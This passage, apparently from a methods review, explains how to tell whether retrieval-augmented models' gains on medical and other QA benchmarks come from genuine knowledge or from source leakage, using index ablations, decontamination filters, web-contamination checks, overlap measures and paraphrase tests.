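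*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with free-text answers. The study tested five open models on ten medical datasets, with PubMed as one of four indexes. On BioASQ questions that ask for a summary, searching PubMed raised the models' scores by an average of 4.4 points on ROUGE-L, a 100-point measure of how closely an answer's wording follows a reference answer. On MedQuAD, a set of expert questions and answers from US National Institutes of Health websites, searching PubMed lowered the average score by 0.6 points, so expert authorship alone doesn't produce a gain. But a model can raise its ROUGE-L score by repeating phrases from the source, so part of the BioASQ improvement may reflect closer wording rather than greater medical accuracy.

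Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026), in *RAG-X*, used 59 expert-curated questions about US preventive care guidelines, with the guidelines as the index. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 35% without retrieval to 71% with it. This is another large gain on questions that were drawn from the indexed documents but not written by a language model.

The search found the answer in the guidelines for only 57.6% of the questions, so the model must have answered at least another 13% correctly without it. Sivakumar and colleagues classify 33.9% of responses as "lucky guesses" and another 49.2% as effective use of the retrieved text. Together these categories make up 83.1% of responses, which is more than the system's accuracy, so some of the responses in them must be wrong.

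Sivakumar and colleagues also report that their search found the answer to at most 34% of PubMedQA questions in the top three passages. The figure in MIRAGE is 79.6%, but Xiong and colleagues checked for the source abstract, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues looked for text that closely matched the reference answer.

### Why else might exams gain less?

The possibility that strong models already know most of what an exam tests can't fully explain the MIRAGE results. Without retrieval, GPT-4 scored almost the same on MedQA (84.0%) and BioASQ (84.3%), yet retrieval lowered its MedQA score and raised its BioASQ score. BioASQ questions have only two options, so more of the correct answers are probably guesses. Allowing for guessing, GPT-4 didn't know the answers to about 31% of the BioASQ questions and about 40% of the MedMCQA questions. MedMCQA therefore left more room to improve, but retrieval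 lowered GPT-4's score on it by 3.2 points.

Exams may also require more reasoning and less lookup. A typical MedQA question describes a patient at length and asks for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment. No passage is likely to discuss that exact patient, so the model has to apply general knowledge to the case. But long case descriptions can't be the whole reason, because MedMCQA also gained little and its questions average only 26 tokens, compared with 24 for PubMedQA.

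PubMedQA was meant to test reasoning. In a sample of 200 questions, Jin and colleagues found that 96.5% required reasoning about quantities when the conclusion was withheld. The annotator who couldn't see the conclusions agreed with the final label 78.0% of the time, and the one who could see them agreed 90.4% of the time. An index with complete abstracts includes the conclusions, so it turns the harder task into the easier one. Whether PubMedQA tests reasoning or lookup therefore depends partly on whether the source is in the index.

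Xiong and colleagues suggest that helpful passages may be hard to find for exam questions. They couldn't check, because the exam sets don't identify supporting documents. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had nine medical students judge the top 16 passages that a typical system retrieves for 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US licensing exam. The students counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported a fact that a good answer needs.

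| Measure | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among the top 16 | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Necessary facts found in the passages | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

The index included PubMed, textbooks and clinical guidelines, so a lack of medical text is an unlikely cause. But a dense retriever can easily miss a fact that distinguishes two diagnoses, because the fact may not look much like a description of the patient. The search also made more basic mistakes. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, it returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B used some of that material in its answer.

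This explanation overlaps with source leakage. A question that repeats an article's title makes the right passage easy to find, while an exam question has no such link to one passage. If poor search limits the gains on exam questions, better search should increase them.

### Exam gains from better search

Kim and colleagues had the model answer first without retrieval and used its reasoning as the search query. They also trained a filter on the students' judgments to discard irrelevant passages. On 500 MedQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.2% without retrieval and 63.6% with ordinary retrieval. With both changes, it scored 74.0%, turning a loss of 3.6 points into a gain of 6.8 on the same questions and document collection.

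The benefit was smaller for stronger models. Averaged over five sets that test medical knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 82.5% without retrieval, 79.9% with ordinary retrieval and 81.5% with both changes. Qwen3.5-27B also scored highest without retrieval. Limited room to improve couldn't explain GPT-4's results in MIRAGE, but it seems to matter more for these models. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned much of what is in common medical collections, while irrelevant passages can still lead them to wrong answers.

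Repeated searches can help too. In Huang and colleagues' system, the model first restates a question as a list of clinical details. It then searches, looks for gaps in the evidence, and searches again if necessary before answering. Across their five models, MedQA accuracy rose by 8.6 to 25.3 points over the closed-book score. With DeepSeek-V3.1, it rose from 77.5% to 83.6% when the system could search only once, and to 90.0% when it could search repeatedly. Huang and colleagues don't report results for the same steps without search, so some of the improvement may come from analyzing the case several times.

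The same system raised average PubMedQA accuracy from 43.9% to 56.3%, even though its index held only textbooks and StatPearls, not the source papers. Always answering "yes" would score almost as high, so the models may simply have answered "maybe" less often.

*Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) reports the opposite order of gains from MIRAGE. Its system retrieves images of whole pages from medical papers, which preserves tables and figures. A language model filters the results, and a model that can read images searches up to three times while keeping notes.

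| Question set | No retrieval | One search, text chunks | Full system | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 71.4 | 74.8 | 79.4 | +8.0 |
| MedMCQA | 62.4 | 66.2 | 69.2 | +6.8 |
| MMLU-Med | 83.7 | 86.2 | 88.6 | +4.9 |
| PubMedQA | 73.7 | 73.3 | 77.2 | +3.5 |

All three exam sets gained more than PubMedQA, which is evidence against a general rule that retrieval doesn't help with exams. A single search of filtered text chunks, without page images, raised the MedQA score by 3.4 points. The same search barely changed the score on PubMedQA, whose source articles Chen and colleagues had removed from the index.

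The PubMedQA row needs caution, because 73.7% without retrieval is far above the closed-book scores in the other studies. It is closer to the 78.0% that a human annotator scored when given the abstract without its conclusion. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference, and in their table they credit Xiong and colleagues with a closed-book score of 78.2% for GPT-3.5, when Xiong and colleagues reported 36.0%. If the model received the abstracts in every condition, removing the source articles from the index would show little about source leakage. The exam results don't have this problem, although they come from a single run.

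## Which changes to the index reveal where a gain comes from?

Exam questions and questions taken from papers differ in difficulty, style and subject, so a difference in their gains can have several causes. A developer can rule out most of them by keeping the questions fixed and changing only what the model can retrieve. If accuracy on generated questions depends on their source documents, deleting those documents from the index should lower that accuracy.

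Deleting a question's source document from the index is easy when the benchmark records its sources. The result is harder to interpret because the document may contain a fact that users need, and other documents may repeat that fact.

### Six versions of the same test

The table lists what the model could receive along with the question about lettuce seedlings.

| Label | What the model receives | In the lettuce example |
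|---|---|---|
| C0 | No text | The question and its four options |
| C1 | Chunks from the full index | The source chunk and four others |
| C2 | Chunks from the index without the source document and its near-duplicates | Five other chunks about slugs or lettuce |
| C3 | The source chunk, without a search | The passage that gives 31% |
| C4 | Irrelevant text of the same length | Five chunks retrieved for a question about beekeeping |
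| C5 | Chunks from an index in which an independently written text replaces the source | A gardening column that reports the trial in its own words |

Near-duplicates include a preprint of the same paper and a review that repeats its figures. A separate trial with a similar result can stay in the index, because it is part of the information available in the rest of the corpus.

When a developer changes the index, everything in the prompt except the retrieved chunks should stay the same. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark about documents that change over time, uses the same prompt for retrieved documents as for documents supplied directly, changing only the documents. If the developer removes the source chunk, the next-best chunk should replace it so that the model still receives five chunks.

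When a system searches repeatedly, the developer has to block the source in every search, not just the first, or delete it from the index. *Re:CAP* (2026) describes a system that looks for gaps in what it has retrieved and searches again. In one test, the researchers deleted correct passages from its first list of results but left them in the index. The system found all the deleted passages again for at least 97.8% of the 91 questions.

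### Splitting the gain

The retrieval gain is C1 − C0. Adding and subtracting C2 and C4 splits it into three parts:

C1 − C0 = (C1 − C2) + (C2 − C4) + (C4 − C0)

The first part is how much the score depends on the source and its near-duplicates. The second is how much the rest of the corpus helps, and the third is the effect of a longer prompt containing passages. Because C2 and C4 cancel out, the parts always add up to the gain, whether or not they measure what the developer intended.

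Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 generated questions with these results, which are invented:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No text (C0) | 52% |
| Irrelevant text (C4) | 55% |
| Index without the sources (C2) | 64% |
| Index with independent texts in place of the sources (C5) | 76% |
| Full index (C1) | 84% |
| Source chunk handed over (C3) | 90% |

The retrieval gain is 32 points. Of these, 20 depend on the source documents, 9 come from the rest of the corpus, and 3 come from the prompt. For questions not generated from this corpus, the 9-point gain is a better guide than the full 32 points to how much search might help, although those questions would differ in other ways too.

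Giving the model the source chunk raises accuracy by another 6 points. Those points were lost because searches missed the chunk or returned distracting text with it. Even with the source, the model gets the remaining 10% of questions wrong, because it misreads the passage or the question is faulty.

That last share can be large. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct supporting documents for HotpotQA questions, its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 83.8%. It still got about one question in six wrong, and search could not have caused those errors.

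### What irrelevant text can do

Irrelevant text can raise a score, so a passage about bees might help with a question about slugs. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested xRAG, a system that compresses each passage into a single vector for the model to read. xRAG answered 11,313 TriviaQA questions with no passage, with a passage assigned from another question, and with the passage retrieved for the question.

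| Input | F1 | Outputs containing an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 19.4 | 57.0% |
| Another question's passage | 24.8 | 56.5% |
| The question's own passage | 29.9 | 65.7% |

F1 measures how much the words in an output overlap with those in an accepted answer, and penalizes extra words. About half of the F1 gain appeared even with the wrong passage. But the wrong passage didn't make outputs reliably more likely to contain a correct answer, so it probably mainly changed how the model phrased its outputs.

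A multiple-choice test can have the same problem if the grader rejects outputs that don't clearly choose an option, which may explain SmolLM3's large gains in the Argonne study.

Irrelevant text can also lower scores. Arabzadeh and colleagues tested models on AIME problems with passages chosen at random from general collections. The scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't change, but that of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 78.3% with no text to 73.3%. With retrieved reasoning traces, the open model scored 85.0%, which is 6.7 points higher than with no text and 11.7 higher than with random text. The 11.7-point gain is less certain than it looks, because the drop with random passages amounts to only three of 60 problems.

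Training also affects this comparison. In another experiment, Oh and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about scientific papers from compressed text. After training, its F1 score rose from 14.2 to 21.3 with the right paper and fell from 10.9 to 7.2 with the wrong one. A model trained to rely on retrieved text may do badly when its source is missing, even if a version trained to answer from memory would have done better. Removing the source measures how much such a model relies on the text, which can be more than retrieval adds over the best alternative.

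The choice of irrelevant text matters too. Passages retrieved for another question have the right format but are easy for a capable model to ignore. Text that is on the right subject but doesn't contain the answer is more likely to mislead. *RIVO* (2026) describes a way to collect such text for testing search agents. A language model breaks each question into simpler queries, a dense retriever finds the top ten documents for each query, and the researchers remove every document that supports part of the answer.

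An index with its sources removed produces something similar. It returns chunks about slugs that don't report the trial, and one of them might mention 18% in another context. If C2 is lower than C4, related text does more harm than unrelated text. The middle term of the equation is then negative, and the part attributed to the sources can exceed the whole gain.

### Why source removal gives only an upper bound

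Suppose a grower hears about the lettuce trial from a neighbour and asks the system how much the cold treatment helped. The grower has never seen the paper, so the question hasn't leaked from it. But if the paper is the only document that reports the trial, deleting it makes the question unanswerable.

Deleting a source therefore removes both an unfair advantage and a fact that the index legitimately supplies. C1 − C2 includes the effects of both, so it is an upper bound on source leakage. In the invented example, leakage accounts for at most 20 of the 32 points.

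Replacing each source with an independently written text helps to separate the two:

C1 − C2 = (C1 − C5) + (C5 − C2)

C5 − C2 measures the gain from having the fact in the index, in any wording. C1 − C5 measures the additional gain from the source's own wording. In the example, these gains are 12 and 8 points.

The replacement text has to be worded independently of both the question and the source. A language model told to paraphrase the lettuce paper would probably keep most of its vocabulary. It would be better to give a horticultural writer a short note stating only the finding and ask for a paragraph on it. The paragraph would still need the 31% figure and perhaps the temperature, so some overlap is unavoidable.

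A writer may also explain the finding more clearly than the paper did, which would make the comparison understate the advantage of the original wording. Developers can check for this by giving the model each version directly, without a search. If the model is more accurate with the new text than with the source chunk, the new text isn't a fair substitute.

Replacing texts also cannot show how often the index would contain the answer to a question written independently of the corpus, because every question in this test asks about a fact that a document in the corpus once stated. An exam may ask about many facts that the corpus never contained, so measuring how often the index has the answer requires independently written questions.

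The upper bound also fails if copies of the answer stay in the index. Suppose abstracts left in the index raise accuracy on 100 of the 1,000 questions from 60% to 90%. This makes overall accuracy without the sources 3 points too high, so the apparent dependence on them is 3 points too low.

#### When two texts can do the same job

If a paper and a review both give the answer, deleting only one of them may change nothing. A developer who tested them separately could conclude that neither mattered, although deleting both would make the question unanswerable.

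Whole sources can substitute for each other in this way. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan et al., 2025) introduces CompactDS, a collection of 639 million documents from 12 sources. In one set of tests, the full collection raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on five benchmarks from 48.3% to 52.2%. Mathematical text alone raised it to 50.7%, a gain of 2.4 points. But removing the mathematical text from the full collection lowered the score by only 1.2 points, because other sources partly replaced it.

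The changes from excluding each source in turn add up to 1.5 points, compared with a total gain of 3.9. The sum is smaller partly because excluding some sources helped. For example, the average rose to 53.0% without one collection of academic papers.

The three-part split has the same limitation, because it measures a source's value while the rest of the corpus is still available. C3 − C4 estimates its value without other documents. In the invented example, C3 − C4 is 35 points, while the split gives 20. Handing over the source also avoids failed searches, so overlap in the corpus doesn't account for all of the 15-point difference.

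### Finding the other copies

Deleting only the source chunk rarely removes its finding from the index. A neighbouring chunk may overlap with it, and the paper's abstract and conclusion may repeat the finding. Some corpora, like Argonne's, also hold separate abstracts. A developer should therefore delete the whole document, then look for other versions of it and for documents that cite it.

An imprecise copy can still reveal the answer. For example, an abstract reporting that cold treatment cut slug damage "by about a third" would be enough, because only one of the four options is close to a third.

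In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such copies can distort a test. They covered text in long documents instead of deleting it from an index. Each model received six pages, which included the marked evidence and a copy of the same fact, usually on another page. They then covered either the marked evidence or every copy they knew of. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct.

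| Model | Marked evidence covered | All known copies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Covering only the marked evidence could have led a researcher to conclude that the answers barely depended on the document. Covering random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers, so the damage to the page doesn't explain the drop. Each figure is based on only 25 to 32 questions, and Yuan and colleagues chose questions that had copies.

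In a broader sample of 154 questions, 19.5% had an exact copy of a required fact outside the marked evidence. Human reviewers found copies that this count had missed, and correcting for them raises the estimate to 30–33%. Copies were especially common in financial reports, which often repeat a figure in several statements. These counts cover only copies within one document, and a corpus of research papers could hold many more in reviews and citing articles.

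#### A search that removes too much and one that removes too little

Yuan and colleagues also tried to find copies automatically. A model wrote the fact as one sentence and listed its key strings, such as numbers and names. Software then collected text from pages that contained a key string or ranked among BM25's top ten for the fact. The model then judged whether each candidate alone established the same fact.

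Accepting every passage with a key string found 88% of the pages that held copies, but only a quarter of the pages it flagged were correct. "41%" can appear in a document for many reasons. With the model's check, 68% of flagged pages were correct, but the method found only 55% of the pages with copies. (These figures include copies that a reviewer added afterwards.)

A developer could run the test twice, once removing every passage that contains a key string and once removing only the confirmed copies. The first method probably deletes too much, and the second probably leaves some copies behind. When Yuan and colleagues covered text by each method, 8–21% of correct answers stayed correct with the key-string method and 32–38% with the confirmed-copy method. When they covered the copies marked by their annotation process, 20–24% stayed correct, and the figure for each of the three models tested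 this way was between that model's other two.

To search a research corpus for the lettuce paper, one might use "31%" and "slugs" together as key strings, then read the matches to check their meaning. Searching citation records would also find reviews that describe the trial without repeating the number.

The questions that a model still answers correctly after the removal are also worth reading, especially those it got wrong without any text. In Yuan and colleagues' study, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 19 questions even though the researchers had covered what they believed was the only statement of the relevant fact. For 14 of them, the fact was still visible somewhere.

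### Removing reasoning traces

In the Argonne trace indexes, every generated question had its own entry. Skipping that entry when the model answers the question is equivalent to deleting a source document. Question identifiers make this simple, but near-copies take more care to exclude.

The group wrote one question per chunk, so two questions can come from the same paper. One might ask how much less leaf area the treated lettuce lost, and another might ask which treatment reduced the loss by 31%. A trace for the second question would reveal the answer to the first. Excluding all traces from the same source document would prevent this leak, and a search by meaning could find traces from other papers that discuss the same result.

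For mathematics problems, Singh and colleagues removed traces only for questions with the same correct answer. That filter would miss this case because the two answers differ.

The result could settle much of the uncertainty about the Argonne study, in which traces raised scores by 23.3 points on the generated questions and 18.0 on the exam questions without mathematics. If removing a question's own trace and its near-copies reduced the 23.3-point gain to about 5 points, most of the gain would depend on traces about the same question. If about 18 points remained, the traces would mostly supply knowledge or methods that also help with other questions.

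Arabzadeh and colleagues avoided this issue by building their index from separate problems. They also tested an index that replaced the reasoning traces with the final written solutions to the same problems. On AIME, this lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 80.0% to 68.3% and GPT-5's from 91.7% to 81.7%, which is below GPT-5's score without retrieval. Both indexes used the same problems, so similarity between stored and test problems can't fully explain the benefit of the traces.

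Their control with random web passages shows that longer prompts alone didn't produce the gains. It doesn't test whether even an unrelated worked solution would help, perhaps by encouraging the model to set out its steps. Random traces would be a better control, like the random instructions Alkiek and colleagues used.

### Filters for very large collections

Developers of large retrieval collections often run a decontamination filter, which removes text that closely matches test questions. These filters mainly target copies of the test itself and do little about source leakage.

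CompactDS contains about 380 billion words from web pages, books, papers and forums. Lyu and colleagues built it partly because MassiveDS, which Shao and colleagues released in 2024, needed more than 12 terabytes of memory for fast searches. CompactDS needs 456 gigabytes, so it is more practical to remove different sources and repeat a test each time.

With ten retrieved passages, CompactDS raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU-Pro from 39.8% to 53.1%. MMLU-Pro's questions weren't written from CompactDS, so this is evidence that retrieval can help substantially with questions written independently of the corpus, provided that the corpus doesn't contain the test.

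To guard against that, Lyu and colleagues compared each paragraph with every test question using sequences of 13 words. They removed a paragraph if its Jaccard similarity to a question exceeded 70%:

Similarity = sequences found in both texts / distinct sequences found in either text

This measure depends heavily on length. A 26-word question contains 14 sequences of 13 words. A 256-word paragraph that includes the whole question contains 244, so the similarity is only 14/244, or about 6%. Even a paragraph containing only the question and a ten-word answer has a similarity of 14/24, or 58%, and would survive the filter.

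Arabzadeh and colleagues used the same measure with a threshold of 5%. That threshold would catch the long paragraph, but a small change in wording can still prevent a match. Changing the tenth word of a 20-word question, for example, alters every 13-word sequence in it.

Lyu and colleagues report that their filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and AGI Eval, a set of standardized exam questions. Scores on GPQA rose slightly, and those on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose more. Lyu and colleagues suspect that repeated text in the retrieved passages had disturbed the model's reasoning. The filter's threshold was so high that many copies of the tests could have remained, so the small losses are only weak evidence that the copies had little effect.

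Neither filter would remove the source of the lettuce question. The question and the paper's sentence share at most nine consecutive words, "at 12 °C for nine days before planting out". A developer could truthfully report that the index had been decontaminated even if it still contained the source of every generated question.

### Answers on the open web

A system that searches the live web may find the test itself, including the answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, studied search agents on the benchmarks Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell.

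Blocking a page is the web version of a removal test, since a researcher can't delete the page but can stop an agent from opening it. The test supports a causal claim because the questions stay the same. The answers to only about 3% of questions turned up this way, so blocking those pages could lower the overall score by at most about 3 points.

But blocking one site leaves any answers posted on others. Wang and colleagues also looked for answers on flashcard sites, forums and exam-preparation pages. On 2,089 MedMCQA questions, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found a page with both the question and its answer for 507, or 24%. It answered about 95% of those 507 correctly.

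Web search raised the agent's overall accuracy on MedMCQA from 72.5% to 87.3%. If the agent would also have answered 72.5% of the 507 questions correctly without search, those questions contributed about 5.4 of the 14.9 points gained. They could have contributed more if they were harder than average, and the agent might have kept some of that gain by finding other evidence if those pages had been unavailable. A run with the pages blocked would measure how much of the gain depended on them.

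By comparing groups of questions, Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raises scores by up to 4%. On 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions whose search results included no suspicious web address. But it found an explicit answer for only three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points. On MedMCQA, where published answers were much more common, the same subtraction gives −2.9 points. The questions that lead an agent to suspicious sites probably differ in difficulty from the others, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of leaked answers.

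Finding an answer online doesn't necessarily raise the score either. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited a page that contained both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaked answers can't have added much.

Estimating inflation with a formula doesn't replace testing for it by blocking pages. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions. For 13.8% of them, the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They multiplied this share by the models' reported accuracy and by 0.4 to estimate an inflation of 4 points. The estimate depends largely on the factor of 0.4, which they didn't test by blocking any pages.

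Checking an agent's search records is an alternative when a blocked run is too expensive. *Agent2World* (2025) describes such a check for an agent that researches how to write simulations as code. The researchers compared everything the agent retrieved with the correct programs and found no shared sequence of ten words or symbols in any of 50 cases. This makes direct copying unlikely, although renaming a few variables could hide it. The lettuce question would also pass this check, because the longest sequence it shares with its source is nine words.

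## How can the questions be changed to expose dependence on their source?

If a retrieval gain depends on wording that a question shares with its source, rewording the question should shrink the gain, even with the same index. Before rewording, a developer can measure how much the questions and passages overlap. Stronger tests use questions from documents outside the index, or questions written by someone who hasn't seen the findings.

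Some benchmarks replace the names in their questions and documents, or use invented documents. This keeps models from answering from memory, but a search program can trace the questions to their sources as easily as before.

### Three measures of overlap

The first measure counts shared word sequences of a fixed length, such as two or five words:

Shared sequences = the question's sequences that also appear in the passage / all sequences in the question

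Jaccard similarity, which the decontamination filters applied to 13-word sequences, also works for single words and then ignores their order:

Jaccard similarity = distinct words in both texts / distinct words in either text

Embedding similarity compares the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. For lists *a* and *b*, it is usually the cosine:

Cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

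The top of the fraction is the dot product of the two lists, and the bottom is the product of their Euclidean lengths. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96, though real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.

The table shows the word-based measures for the sentence about lettuce seedlings and two questions about it. One question copies the paper's wording ("By how much does holding lettuce seedlings at 12 °C for nine days before planting out reduce the leaf area lost to slugs?"). The other paraphrases it ("How much less do slugs eat if young salad crops spend just over a week in the cold first?").

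| Measure | Copied wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word sequences shared | 11 of 22 (50%) | 0 of 18 |
| Five-word sequences shared | 5 of 19 (26%) | 0 of 15 |
| Jaccard similarity | 17/31 (0.55) | 3/41 (0.07) |
| Question's words found in the sentence | 17 of 23 (74%) | 3 of 19 (16%) |

Both questions ask for the same figure, which may appear only in the lettuce paper. Low overlap therefore shows that a question's wording doesn't depend on the source, but its answer still might.

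As with those filters, a longer passage lowers the Jaccard similarity. In a chunk with 120 distinct words, the copied question would score about 0.13 instead of 0.55. Passage length doesn't lower the share in the last row this way. Huang and colleagues used both measures to compare human documents with Llama 3's rewrites. Jaccard similarity stayed below 0.6, and the share of the human text's words found in the rewrite stayed below 75%, while embeddings indicated that the meaning was preserved.

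Embedding similarity would probably rate the paraphrase as close to the sentence, but it would do the same for any passage about slugs and lettuce. It can also miss copying. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) studied RETRO, a language model that retrieves text while predicting what comes next. RETRO's improvement from retrieval correlated more strongly with the number of shared words than with embedding distance. The two measures had a rank correlation of only 0.46, so it makes sense to report both.

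### A threshold too high to catch borrowed wording

Zhao, Fountas and Wang used all three kinds of measure in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (November 2026). They built a reference book for language models from 48 chess videos and tested it on 110 multiple-choice questions from 24 other videos about the same 12 openings.

To check for leakage, they compared each test question with 174 questions generated from the 48 training videos and with 2,564 chunks of those videos' transcripts. The table gives the average similarity to the closest match.

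| Measure | Closest of 174 generated questions | Closest of 2,564 chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word sequences | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Cosine, words weighted by rarity | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Cosine, latent semantic analysis | 0.42 | 0.43 |

(Latent semantic analysis is an older kind of embedding based on which words tend to occur together.)

No test question reached 0.8 on any measure, which Zhao and colleagues say rules out "trivial lexical leakage." This is a reasonable check for near-duplicates among the generated questions, but it is less informative for the chunks. Two texts can reach a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 only if the shorter has at least 80% as many distinct words as the longer. The chunks were 220 tokens long, so if one had 120 distinct words, a question would need at least 96 to reach the threshold. Even a question copied word for word from a transcript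 would have a Jaccard similarity below 0.8. The count of two-word sequences should catch such a copy, but it would miss the lettuce question, which takes most of its words from the paper but shares only half of its two-word sequences with it.

Measuring the 174 generated questions against the same chunks would be more useful, because those chunks are known to contain their sources. If these questions also averaged about 0.18, Jaccard similarity couldn't distinguish between questions written from the transcripts and questions written without them. Zhao and colleagues don't report this comparison.

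As a reference point, *OBLIQ-IR* compares the word overlap of its generated queries with that of the benchmark's official ones. The overlap was similar on three of four tasks, but on the fourth, which involves half-remembered speeches in Congress, the generated queries shared considerably more common words with their sources.

### Questions from documents outside the index

The accuracy scores in the chess study are more informative than its overlap figures. One of the systems that Zhao and colleagues tested simply searched the transcripts of the 48 training videos. The table shows how much this search raised each model's score.

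| Model | Gain on questions from the indexed videos | Gain on questions from other videos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.1 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.6 | 4.5 |
| Mean | 15.1 | 2.3 |

The index and the openings were the same in both columns. In a second experiment, with Photoshop tutorials, transcript search raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by 40.2 points on questions from the indexed videos and by 9.7 points on the other questions.

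Source leakage does not explain all of the difference. A video may explain a move that no other video mentions, and a learner could reasonably ask about it. The questions from the indexed videos had also passed a filter that favors retrieval. Zhao and colleagues kept a question only if a model had failed it without help and the lecturer's words at that moment supported the answer.

Still, the design is easy to copy. A developer can keep some documents out of the index, generate questions from indexed and excluded documents with the same prompt and filters, and compare the gains. The questions would have the same style, and any difference in gains would come from whether the index contains their sources.

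### Deleting shared phrases

Leakage checks often look for long shared sequences. An experiment from August 2026 suggests that these contribute little to making a text easy to find. In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, Rabby and Auer (2026) divided about 58,000 scientific papers into parts such as methods, results and claims. They hid one part of a paper and used the rest as a query to search for it among the corresponding parts of all the papers.

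In Rabby and Auer's test, BM25 ranked the right text first for 98.9% of queries, and for 96.2% after they deleted every five-word sequence that the query and the right text shared. On their main measure, where chance is 0 bits and a perfect ranking is 14.385, the deletion lowered the score from 14.335 to 14.250. They conclude that the parts of a paper share topics and vocabulary rather than copied phrases.

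Those queries were probably much longer than an exam question, so they had more words left after the deletion. But the source chunk would still rank first for the lettuce question after the same kind of deletion. Removing "at 12 °C for nine days before planting out" leaves "By how much does holding lettuce seedlings reduce the leaf area lost to slugs?" With the invented word counts used earlier, the source chunk's BM25 score falls from 36.2 to 24.3, while the chunk of general advice, which mentions lettuce, slugs, seedlings and planting twice each, now scores 20.2.

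Short matches can also be enough to reveal an answer. In the lettuce example, the model needs to copy only "31%". RETRO's developers found that retrieval still helped when the text shared no more than eight consecutive tokens with what the model had retrieved, and took this as evidence that RETRO did more than copy. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) questions whether an eight-token limit is low enough to support that conclusion.

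### How to run a paraphrase test

A paraphrase test measures the effect of wording directly:

1. Rewrite the stem and all the options, keeping the meaning.
2. Check that the marked option is still the only correct one.
3. Test the model on both versions, closed-book and with retrieval.
4. Subtract the retrieval gain on the rewritten questions from the gain on the originals.

Suppose a model scores 52% closed-book and 84% with retrieval on the original questions, and 50% and 73% on the rewritten ones. The gain from retrieval falls from 32 to 23 points, so 9 points depended on the wording. Comparing only the scores with retrieval would give 11 points, which includes the 2 points the model also lost closed-book.

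Rewriting the stem and options separately also helps, because in most systems the stem affects the search, while the options affect only how the model chooses an answer. If rewriting the options lowers the gain even though the search finds the source as often as before, the model was probably matching words in the options to words in the source. This distinction fails when the system also searches with the options, as the transcript search in the chess study did.

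The amount of rewriting matters a great deal. *FormBench* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, October 2026) includes a paraphrase test for search. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the queries from US patents for products such as coatings and cosmetics, and GPT-4o then rewrote 1,500 of those queries in up to three rounds. The table shows how far search quality fell in a collection of about 994,000 passages, by a measure that gives most credit when the source passage ranks first.

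| Version of the queries | BM25 | Six dense retrievers |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | −22% | −7% to −10% |
| Overlap cut to 75% of its original level or less | −64% | −30% to −37% |
| Overlap cut to 50% or less | −77% | −43% to −52% |

(The table leaves out an OpenAI retriever that almost never found the source, even with the original queries.)

Venugopal and colleagues measured overlap as the share of a query's words that appear in its source, giving rare words more weight. The average share fell from 69% to 26% over the whole procedure. A developer who asked for a single paraphrase would have seen only a small part of the effect.

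Venugopal and colleagues attribute the drop shared by all the retrievers to the rewritten queries being harder in general, and BM25's additional loss to its reliance on exact words. That seems reasonable, but dense retrievers may also benefit from copied wording, so the shared drop could partly reflect source leakage. The researchers also acknowledge that they haven't independently checked whether the rewritten queries kept their meaning, so some may have lost information that any search would need.

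#### Checking that the answer is unchanged

Paraphrasing a question can easily change its answer. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a question about a person's nationality, with the answer "American." A language model that hadn't seen the answer paraphrased it as a question about the person's ethnic background.

Such errors can look like source leakage. The tested system's accuracy fell only from 37.0% to 36.4% when the paraphrasing model saw the correct answers, but fell to 27.4% when that model did not see them. A developer who skipped the check could have attributed the drop of almost 10 points to the system's reliance on the source's wording, when faulty paraphrases caused it.

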